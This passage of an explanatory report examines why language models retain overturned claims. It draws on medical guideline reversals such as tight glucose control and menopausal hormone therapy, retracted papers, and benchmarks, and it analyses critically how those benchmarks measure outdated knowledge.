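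Prasad and Ioannidis propose that evidence to revive a practice should have outcomes and comparison groups at least as rigorous as those in the study that contradicted it. They accept that some subgroup may benefit from the practice. A corrector can use their standard to decide when to reopen a question.

### Twelve ways a recommendation can change

ChronoEvo contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, which Zeng and colleagues sorted into twelve types.

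| Type | What changes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A recommendation appears that the earlier version lacked | 541 |
| Diagnostic change | Diagnostic criteria, tests or testing strategy | 177 |
| Procedural change | When or how to carry out a procedure | 164 |
| Dose or schedule change | Amount, frequency, duration or timing | 152 |
| Strength or certainty change | How firmly the guideline recommends something, or how good the evidence is | 149 |
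| Threshold change | The cut-off at which to act | 116 |
| Population expansion | The advice applies to more people | 104 |
| Monitoring change | Surveillance or follow-up | 76 |
| Removal | Advice disappears with nothing in its place | 75 |
| Replacement | Substantively different advice on the same question | 73 |
| Population restriction | The advice applies to fewer people | 65 |
| Other | Anything else of clinical substance | 17 |

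Deleting the old fact is enough only for the 75 removals, about 4% of the total. Additions make up nearly a third and involve nothing to delete, while the 73 replacements need new advice as well as a deletion. Most of the remaining 60% change part of a recommendation and keep the rest. If a guideline restricts a drug to patients over 65, deleting the whole recommendation stops the model from offering the drug to those patients, who should still get it.

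The part of a claim that changes can be very small. In Gracia's example, the Italian text of the EU directive on databases referred to obtaining, verifying "and" presenting material where it should have said "or". The condition seemed to require all three activities but requires only one.

ChronoEvo's types of change describe how a text changed, but not why. Its "replacement" type covers any substitution, whether the new treatment was better or the old one was harmful. A reversal can also be classified as another type. For example, the reversal on tight glucose control would probably count as a threshold change, although a trial had shown that the old target was dangerous. A corrector should therefore record both the type of change and the reason for it, especially because models retain outdated content more often after some types of change than others.

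The proportions are approximate. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and assigned each a single type, even though a revision may change both a dose and a population. Clinicians reviewed a sample of model answers but did not check the whole benchmark.

### Writing the correction record

A record of an overturned claim could start from the format of *TempoMed*, a dataset of successive medical guidelines. Each entry names the clinical question, gives the prior and current recommendations with the original passages, and summarises the change (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026). The record should also include the scope and exceptions, the dates, and the claims that depend on the overturned one.

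Gracia's experiments suggest why dates and sources matter. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time. This result calls for some caution because the label made the task easy and Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses. Still, it makes sense, since the wording of two plausible legal texts doesn't show which is in force.

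Here is a record for tight glucose control:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old claim | Give critically ill adults enough insulin to keep blood sugar at 80 to 110 mg/dL, because this reduces deaths. |
| Current claim | Start insulin when blood sugar persists at 180 mg/dL or above. The American Diabetes Association then sets a goal of 140 to 180 for most patients, while Honarmand and colleagues favour 140 to 200. |
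| Kind of change | Reversal, in the form of a threshold change. |
| Scope and exceptions | Adults in intensive care. About 110 to 140 may suit selected patients, such as those having heart surgery, if staff can avoid significant hypoglycaemia. High blood sugar still needs treatment. |
| Dates | Old claim from 2001, contradicted in 2009. Current ranges from 2024, with the starting threshold unchanged in 2026. |
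| Sources | NICE-SUGAR for the reversal, the two guidelines for the current ranges. |
| Dependent claims | Insulin protocols that aim for 80 to 110, quality scores that reward readings in that range, estimates of lives or money saved by tight control. |
| Still true | The Leuven trial found fewer deaths in its surgical unit. Tight control neither raised nor lowered deaths in the 2023 trial, which used a dosing algorithm and delayed intravenous feeding. |
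| Reopen if | A trial as rigorous as NICE-SUGAR finds fewer deaths with a lower target, or with targets matched to each patient's usual blood sugar. |

Finding the claims that depended on the old one takes the most work, because no guideline lists them. Someone who knows the subject has to work out what else people concluded from the old claim. For example, computer scientists considered many problems hard because of 3SUM.

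Zeng and colleagues' verification step also serves as a checklist for the finished record. It checks whether the earlier document supports the stated old claim, whether the later one supports the current claim, and whether both address the same question. It also checks whether the recommendation changed in meaning, and whether the change is clinically substantive or only clarifies the wording.

### Sources for the record, and their gaps

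The main source on retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which has been openly available since 2023 through Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) counts 111 reason codes in the database, which help a corrector tell retractions for unreliable results from those for plagiarism. According to *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, the database focuses on retractions and covers only some corrections.

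No list of retractions is complete. When Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database, Crossref had 14,000 retractions on record and Retraction Watch had 43,000, but the combined total was about 50,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* gives more than 130,000 records, though RetractBASE also counts withdrawn papers and draws on more sources.

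Retractions also come late. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, which covers clinical and translational research, reports a median delay of one year after publication for 884 papers. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports a median of 22 months, though 11% of the retractions it covers had no exact date. These figures leave out flawed papers that journals have not yet retracted. Even after a retraction, the article itself may not show it. In *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, only 44% of retracted ear, nose and throat papers had both a linked notice and a "retracted" watermark.

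A retraction database won't help with tight glucose control, since journals don't retract a paper merely because a later trial contradicts it. Successive guideline versions are more useful, but they are hard to obtain and can be years apart. Zeng and colleagues identified 1,266 pairs of successive versions and found usable full text of both for only 379. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) updated its menopause guideline in October 2026 for the first time since 2014, according to NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026). A corrector relying on the guideline alone would have missed any changes in between.

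Overturned claims are easier to identify in law and Internet standards. The EU publishes its corrections in the Official Journal, and the RFC Editor, which publishes Internet standards, marks confirmed errors as "Verified". Gracia extracted 5,445 EU corrections that already contained both the old and the new text.

### When authorities disagree

Menopausal hormone therapy shows how a reversal can itself be revised. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors increasingly prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease, relying on observational studies. The Women's Health Initiative trials contradicted the expected benefit, and prescribing fell steeply. From 2003 the FDA added boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, to the labels of all these products. The warnings covered cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, and did not distinguish between women who started treatment at 50 and those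 who started at 70.

On 10 November 2025 HHS, the US health department, announced that the FDA would begin removing these warnings. The endometrial cancer warning stays on systemic products containing only oestrogen. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026), so a model that tells users the FDA has withdrawn them is wrong.

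In *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and three colleagues set out the agency's reasons. They note that women in the trials were 63 on average, older than most who seek help for new hot flushes. They attribute the extra breast cancers, one per 1,000 women treated in a year, to a progestogen no longer in common use. They argue that the balance of risks is better for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause, and that vaginal products should not carry warnings meant for treatments that act on the whole body. They also credit hormone therapy with large long-term benefits, including 35% less Alzheimer's disease.

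The trial investigators take no position on the boxed warning, but they dispute much of the evidence. In *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (Women's Health Initiative, 2025), they write that no similarly large trial has changed the balance of risks and benefits for oral therapy. Their trials included 8,833 women in their fifties. In earlier comments to the FDA, the Women's Health Initiative (2025) reported that combined oestrogen and progestin raised breast cancer risk in women under 60 by 36% over 20 years (95% confidence interval 9% to 69%). Makary and colleagues write that trials have never found an increase in breast cancer deaths, but the investigators cite a 96% increase after an average of 11 years.

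Critics also object to how the FDA reached its decision. It consulted a panel in July 2025 instead of a formal advisory committee. Nine former members of the trials' safety board, quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote that every panellist argued for removing the warnings. Health researchers told Inside Health Policy that almost all the panellists stood to gain financially (*FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*, 2025). Makary replied that advisory committees are slow and bureaucratic, and often have conflicts of interest themselves.

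The FDA has good reason to object to using one warning for every hormone product and every age. Its case for taking hormones as long-term prevention is much weaker. The Alzheimer's figure comes from a 1996 study, whereas the trials found that hormones harmed cognition in women aged 65 and over and had no lasting benefit for those who took them at 50 to 55. The investigators acknowledge that no trial has tested starting early and continuing for decades, and they consider such a trial infeasible.

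A single record stating that hormone therapy is dangerous, or that it is now safe, would be wrong. The subject needs separate records for separate claims:

- Labels carry a boxed warning about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. The FDA decides this product by product, and had changed nine labels by the end of October 2026.
- Hormones are a reasonable treatment for troublesome hot flushes in younger menopausal women. The FDA, the trial investigators and ACOG agree, with exceptions such as a history of blood clots or stroke. They differ on duration, since the investigators advise the lowest dose for the shortest time and the FDA has dropped that advice.
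- Hormones prevent heart disease. The trials contradicted this for the oral treatments they tested. Long-term use from an early start remains unproven.
- Combined therapy raises the risk of breast cancer. The trials showed this for one combination, and comparable evidence on newer formulations is lacking.

When official bodies still disagree, the record should give each body's position, with its date and supporting evidence, and the model should report the disagreement. The record should also state where each decision applies, because a user may need to follow their own country's regulator regardless of trial results. For a question of cause and effect, a large randomised trial deserves more weight than a regulator's announcement based on older observational studies.

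Corrections should be reversible because the current claim may change again. Even retractions are sometimes reversed, and Retraction Watch has a separate category for reinstated papers. Someone who had trained a model in 2003 to describe all hormone therapy as dangerous would now have to restore the information about using it for hot flushes. That is much easier if they kept the old claim, its source passages and the previous version of the model. But restoring a model's earlier weights also undoes every other correction made since, which is a reason to keep disputed claims out of the weights where possible.

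## Testing whether a model still holds the old claim

A closed-book test can show whether a model still holds an old claim, and often why, but only if it includes more than one kind of question. The published tests mostly use one kind. Their scores also come almost entirely from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 perform. The tests are still useful because they reveal mistakes in test design.

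### What to ask

The simplest test is to ask for the current claim, such as what blood sugar range insulin should aim for in most critically ill adults. A model that answers 80 to 110 mg/dL still asserts the old claim, but the answer doesn't show why. Asking what NICE-SUGAR found can help. A correct answer shows that the model's training data contained the reversal, but a failure to answer doesn't show that the reversal was missing, because models also fail to recall things that were in their data. Sometimes the knowledge cutoff shows that it was missing, as it does for 3SUM in models trained before October 2026.

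A second question asks for the claim as of a past date, such as the range that critical care organisations promoted in 2005. The old claim is the right answer here, and a model that answers "140 to 180" has applied the current claim to the past. The tester should ask what people recommended in 2005 rather than tell the model to behave as if its knowledge ended then. Whether a prompt can simulate an earlier cutoff is a separate problem, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets to study it in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*.

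The most revealing question presents a case that doesn't mention the change but whose answer depends on it, such as a request for insulin orders. This exposes a model that knows the current claim but doesn't apply it. Published tests rarely include such cases, probably because someone has to grade the free-text answers. The gap between knowing and applying can be large. Zeng and colleagues found that even when given the updated guideline, the small model Qwen3-4B recognised a revision in 90.8% of answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%.

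Each question needs a new conversation with search and memory turned off. If the tester asks about NICE-SUGAR and then requests insulin orders in the same conversation, the model has the reversal in its input, so the test is no longer closed-book.

### Eight models on changed medical verdicts

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test that checks only whether a model gives the current claim. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They then used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all 512 by hand.

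Eight models then chose a verdict for each question and briefly explained it, with no documents to consult. They did poorly on the full set, and their average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. On the 512 changed questions, 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. Recall in the table is the share of questions with a given verdict that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the three verdicts.

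| Model | Answers matching the outdated verdict | Recall, outdated verdicts | Recall, latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
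| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely consistently on outdated knowledge. The match rates don't establish this. With three possible verdicts, a model that guessed at random would match the outdated one a third of the time. Over 512 questions, the 95% range for such guessing is

1/3 ± 1.96 × √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 512), or about 29% to 37%.

Five of the eight models fall inside that range. Only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are above it.

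Random guessing is also too generous a comparison, because models tend to favour some verdicts over others. For a model that ignores the question, the expected match rate is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃

where each q is the share of the model's answers that give a particular verdict and each p is the share of questions for which that verdict is the outdated one. Of the 512 outdated verdicts, 152 were "supported", 123 "refuted" and 237 "not enough information". A model that always answered "not enough information" would therefore match the outdated verdict 46% of the time, more than any of the eight, and the latest verdict only 31% of the time. One that always answered "supported" would match 30% of outdated verdicts and 43% of the latest ones. The cautious model would look badly out of date and the agreeable one fairly current, though neither had used any medical knowledge.

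Vladika and colleagues' main measure has the same weakness. They compute an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the model's verdicts that are right, once against the latest verdicts and once against the outdated ones. They take the difference as a sign of how much outdated knowledge a model holds, with a positive difference favouring the latest verdicts. Based on the published label counts, a model that always answered "not enough information" would score −5.2 points, and one that always answered "supported" would score +4.8. Seven of the eight models fall between those values. The exception, Llama 3.3, scored +7.4.

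Averaged recall is a fairer measure because any model that ignores the question scores one third, whichever verdict it prefers. All eight models scored above one third on the outdated verdicts, and six scored higher on those than on the latest verdicts. But chance can move these scores by about four points, so only PMC-LLaMA, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are clearly above one third. The models seem to have learned some of the old verdicts, but they did not know most of the answers, old or new.

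The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge than their verdicts. When asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of a serious bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The 2023 version of that review had found the evidence insufficient. Vladika and colleagues read many such explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, but they give no count.

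Only 115 of the 512 changes were reversals, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. In 237 of the others, the earlier verdict was "not enough information", and in the remaining 160 the latest verdict was. If a model still calls a treatment unproven after a new review has supported it, its answer is out of date, but it isn't repeating an overturned claim.

### Comparing the old claim with other wrong answers

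A multiple-choice test can account for guessing better by including wrong answers that were never recommended. The benchmark in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* does this for 721 guideline changes. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know". Each question appears three times, with the options in different positions.

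GPT-5 chose the current option in 70.7% of answers, the outdated one in 15.1% and the two distractors together in 2.9%. It picked the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as the average distractor, which guessing can't explain. The ratio was closer to three for smaller models, including Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5. Models may sometimes choose the outdated option only because it resembles the right answer. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence that models retain old claims than a 40% match rate with three labels.

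Allowing "I don't know" makes the raw rates harder to compare. GPT-4o chose the outdated option in 7.6% of answers, half GPT-5's rate, but it declined to answer 36.7% of the time. Among answers that gave either the old or the current recommendation, the outdated share was similar for the two models, at 14% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5.

The questions also name the guideline and its year, so it is clear which version is wanted. Users rarely give these details, so models may repeat the old claim more often in ordinary use. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven models were poor at rejecting outdated advice, but the outdated versions it used were artificial, so the result is weaker evidence about claims the models had learned.

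On the same benchmark's questions about what an earlier guideline recommended, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Search tools raised GPT-5's score on these historical questions from 37.7% to as much as 51.9%.

In a further test, models had to agree or disagree with the old and the new statement as of every year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model agrees with the old statement until the guideline changes and with the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases. This standard is strict because each case takes 54 answers, and a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would get all 54 right in only about a third of cases. The small MedGemma 4B agreed with both statements for every year in 53% of cases, so a tester who asked only about the new statement would have marked those cases as passes.

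### The effect of the knowledge cutoff

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tries to isolate the simplest explanation for an outdated answer, that training ended too early. It compares the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, and uses 363 multiple-choice questions generated automatically from the differences. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models answered the questions under identical prompts.

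GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training cutoffs predate the 2023 version, did significantly worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. The study concludes that the improvement comes from more recent training data, not just larger models.

The direction of that result is believable, since a model can't learn a recommendation that nobody has published. But the newer models also had better training in other respects, and LLaMA-3.3-70B is more than five times the size of LLaMA-2-13B. Questions about recommendations that stayed the same between the two versions would have been a control. If the older models had matched the newer models on those questions and done worse only on the changed recommendations, the cutoff would be the likely cause.

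In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that questions generated by a language model can produce a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. A sharp change at the cutoff, or the lack of one, may therefore be partly due to the question format.

On the 721-question guideline benchmark, accuracy was steadily lower for more recent guidelines, even among those published well before training ended, and there was no sharp drop at the cutoff. COVID-19 treatment may be unusual because so many people wrote about each change at once, whereas news of an ordinary guideline revision spreads slowly. A training cutoff a few months after a reversal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned it.

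### Retracted papers

Retractions are convenient for testing because each has a public date and an official notice. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had raised serious concerns. The team gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of the research.

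None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale from one to four stars, 73% of the papers averaged above three, the level for internationally excellent work. The cutoff explains little of this, since only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after it. The team had accidentally entered two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these scored 1.01 and 1.13, which showed that the model could use a retraction when it was in the input.

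The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the 610 answers were wholly or partly positive, and the model called a claim false in only seven. It endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the paper was retracted in 2012. It was more careful about COVID-19, the subject of three of the five claims it expressed doubt about every time.

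The team didn't ask about similar claims from sound papers as a control, so a general tendency to agree could account for part of the two thirds. Some of the claims may also be true despite the retraction. And asking a model to rate a paper's quality doesn't show whether it is unaware of the retraction or knows about it and doesn't use that knowledge.

In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked models directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Without search, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three recognised the same 14 papers, while independent answers at those rates would have agreed on fewer than one on average, so the models were not guessing. But the reasons they gave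 for the retractions were usually wrong.

The prompt may have lowered these scores. It told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text provided didn't mention a retraction. For less famous papers, the training data are a more likely explanation. Gracia sampled retracted papers in one large academic corpus and found that, for 79% of them, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A closed-book question about such a paper mostly tests whether the training data mentioned the retraction in some other source.

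The false alarm rate depends heavily on which valid papers serve as controls. Thelwall used ordinary journal articles and found only 28 false claims of retraction among about 48,800 answers based on titles and abstracts. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a harder test by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 valid ones by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has had very many papers retracted. The rest were by other researchers called J. Boldt.

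On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, so they were evidently judging partly by the author's reputation. If the only controls had been unrelated papers, this reliance on reputation would have looked like knowledge of individual retractions.

Using a retracted paper and recognising its retraction are separate results, as a study of stem cell research shows. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, for each of 93 retracted papers, which study had reached a particular conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in about half of the 93. Grok 3 did so in 69 answers and recognised 32 retractions. DeepSeek-V3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it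 invented references in 82. None of the three called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

Web search doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, several of which search the web or a database of papers. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, its retraction status and the reason for the retraction.

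ChatGPT 5 got all five right for eight papers, Claude for seven, and ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for six. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper. The grading was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. With only 15 papers, the uncertainty interval around ChatGPT 5's result runs from about 30% to 75%, so the order of the leading tools is very uncertain. The study did not test any model both with and without search, so it can't show how much search contributed.

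A grader also has to allow models to discuss retracted work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes the score

R = 1 − U ÷ max(1, C)

where C is the number of citations that support a claim and U is the number of retracted papers used as support without a warning. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them an unflagged retracted paper, scores 0.9. Neutral discussion of a retraction costs nothing. On broad topics a careless system may still score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score is informative only for questions where retracted papers are common.

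### A worked test for tight glucose control

The correction record for tight glucose control contains most of the material for a test. Each of the example questions below needs several wordings.

| Item | Example | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A ventilated adult with pneumonia has had repeated readings of 215 mg/dL. Write the insulin orders, including the target. | Starts insulin and aims for 140 to 180 or 140 to 200 |
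| Current claim | What blood sugar range should insulin aim for in most critically ill adults? | Either of those ranges, with exceptions |
| Past date | What range did critical care organisations promote in 2005? | 80 to 110 |
| Evidence | What did the NICE-SUGAR trial find? | More deaths with the lower target |
| Dependent claim | A hospital wants to reward units for readings of 80 to 110. Is this a good quality measure? | No, because it rewards a discredited target |
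| Exception | Could a lower target suit a patient after heart surgery? | Possibly 110 to 140, if staff can avoid significant hypoglycaemia |

Withholding insulin at a blood glucose of 215 is also wrong, so a model that has overcorrected will fail the case. The exception detects a model that has learned to reject every lower target.

Free-text answers avoid the problem of favoured labels, but they take time to grade. If the tester adds multiple-choice questions for speed, they need these controls:

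- Put the old range, the current range, two invented ranges and "I don't know" in every position equally often. The old claim has a hold on the model only if it attracts clearly more answers than the invented ranges do.
- Ask yes-or-no questions in pairs, one proposing 80 to 110 and the other 140 to 180. A model that says yes to both is agreeing with whatever it reads.
- Include questions on intensive care advice that hasn't changed. If the model fails those as well, it has a general weakness in the subject.
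- Run the options without the question. This shows which answer the model prefers when it has nothing to go on.

The pattern across the free-text questions then indicates the model's condition.

| Current claim | NICE-SUGAR result | Insulin orders | Range in 2005 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Unknown | Old | Old | The data lacked the reversal, or the model failed to learn it |
| Old | Correct | Old | Old | The model learned of the reversal, but the old claim still prevails |
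| Current | Correct | Old | Old | The model knows the current claim but doesn't apply it |
| Current | Correct | Current | Old | The model has dropped the old claim, if it also passes the dependent claim |
| Current | Correct | Current | Current, or denies the old advice | The model no longer uses the old claim but has lost the history |
| Varies between runs | Any | Varies between runs | Any | Neither claim reliably prevails, so report how often each appears |

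The strength of the evidence from a perfect score depends on the number of test cases. If a model fails a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a model that passes 60 out of 60 cases could still be failing one in twenty. Repeating the same wording 60 times gives much weaker evidence, because it measures only the randomness in the model's answers to that wording. The cases should vary the patient, the type of document requested and how the user describes the problem.

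For the top row, the tester can compare the date of the reversal with the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff came later, only a search of the training data can show whether it includes the reversal. Few developers publish that data, though OLMo's is public.

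## Why language models keep overturned claims

Language models keep overturned claims mainly because they are trained to predict text, and much of that text states the old claim. Other causes make this worse: most text has no reliable sign of its date or authority, a new statement doesn't erase an old one, and a model can learn the new statement without changing the conclusions that were based on the old one. The evidence for these causes ranges from word counts to experiments in which researchers controlled everything a model learned.

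### Older claims appear in more texts

Vladika and colleagues searched for Cochrane reviews in Dolma, the public corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. They found the exact name of the Cochrane journal 144,493 times. The average number of times a review's title appears falls almost steadily with each later year of publication. Earlier reviews have had longer to spread to other articles and websites.

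The title counts show that older reviews are better represented, but they don't show that this caused any wrong answers. They are indirect evidence, because they don't capture what a page says about a review. Some pages may mention an old review only to say that a newer one has replaced it. OLMo 2 also matched outdated verdicts no more often than guessing would.

The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect that it would. Suppose that 1,000 texts follow the words "insulin should aim for a blood sugar of" with the old range, and 50 follow them with the current one. If the model gives the old range probability p and the current range 1 − p, its total penalty on these texts is

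−1000 ln p − 50 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 1000/1050, or about 95%, because the 50 texts with the current range get no extra weight for being correct. A model that always picks the most likely continuation would give the old range every time, while one that samples according to the probabilities would give the current range about once in 21 answers.

The wording of the question can shift this balance enough to change which claim the model favours. Suppose 45 of the 50 newer texts mention 2024, but only 15 of the 1,000 older ones do. If the question also mentions 2024, the best prediction gives the current range a probability of 45/60, or 75%.

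### Knowledge that is older than the cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on frequency by testing which version of a text a model knows best. Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

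The RedPajama model best knew the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy from March 2023. The training data also contained Wikipedia text from other sources, mainly Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. A new crawl picks up many old pages, and software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Old versions therefore appeared repeatedly, while the 2023 copy typically appeared once.

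The Pythia models provide something close to a controlled experiment because they were trained on the same corpus with and without deduplication. The ordinary corpus includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it have a sharp effective cutoff in that month. Deduplication removed the extra copies, and the effective cutoff moved earlier and became less sharp. Changing how often a version of an article appeared in training changed which version the models predicted best. However, the test measured how well the models predicted articles, and their answers to questions may not follow the same pattern.

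Official cutoffs are unreliable because a model's knowledge can end before or after them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. The model's own output put the cutoff at September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff.

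A model's knowledge may not have a single effective date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 2 on 18 questions whose answers change over the years, wording each question three ways. The models' answers did not consistently point to one current year.

### Missing dates and missing authority

The training penalty does not depend on a text's truth, source or date. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that when the corpus contains contradictory answers, the model may output one at random or the most frequent one.

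Training gives a retraction notice no special treatment. Thelwall notes that the retracted paper may survive in archived copies from before the notice and in Wikipedia pages that rely on it. A person who reads the notice can discount all of those pages at once, but training adjusts the model to predict the notice and still adjusts it to predict the other pages as written. This follows from how training works, but how much it affects answers about a particular paper is a separate question.

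Dates in training texts would help models distinguish old claims from current ones. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on records of 25,000 invented people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. When each record began with its year, models that saw the records in random order could answer questions about any year reasonably well. Ordinary web text rarely has such a clear label.

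The same experiment showed that the order of training affects how hard a fact is to change later. Some models saw each person's records in date order and others saw them shuffled. Zhao and Zhu then trained each model on a new value until it became more probable than the old one. Models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps, whether or not the records carried dates. The number of steps roughly follows

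N = D ÷ (η × A × G)

where D is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new values, G is the size of the first push that training gives the weights, η is the learning rate and A is a constant. In the smallest models without dates, the gap was 1.27 times as large after training in date order, but the push was 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts about 45% as many steps. The actual figures were 51 steps against 88, or 58%.

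Standard training mixes text from all periods, and Zhao and Zhu's result suggests that this makes old facts harder to overwrite. *TiMoE* (2025) proposes to avoid the mixing by training a separate part of the model on each period. But Zhao and Zhu's models trained in date order also forgot the earlier values, so they would not meet the requirement to report an old claim as history. The result may also not carry over to practice, because their largest model had only 682 million weights and the invented biographies they used are much tidier than medical literature.

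Models keep some trace of when they learned something in their activations, the numbers they compute while processing a text. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six stages and found that its activations for material from each stage lined up in the order of training. After 30 more rounds of training on a shuffled mixture, a simple classifier could still detect the order with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But models aren't necessarily trained on texts in the order they were published. If a model is trained on a 2004 article after a report of the 2009 trial, the trace makes the older claim look newer.

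### When the model prefers the older of two answers

A model can also learn the current claim and still produce the old one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 20,148 questions whose answers had changed roughly five or more times since 2000. The largest Llama 2 model had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

The team then tried to make the model answer as of 2022, which they call temporal alignment. They fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to 5,000 undated questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. On new questions, its score for overlap with the correct 2022 answer rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Stating the year in the prompt, along with a few examples, worked almost as well, at 27.4. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not make the model's answers more current, so practice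 with the question format can't explain the gain.

This controlled experiment is good evidence that the model had learned some newer answers without using them. But even the aligned model scored poorly, so this explains only part of the problem. The model was easiest to align to 2019, probably because its training data contained less about later years.

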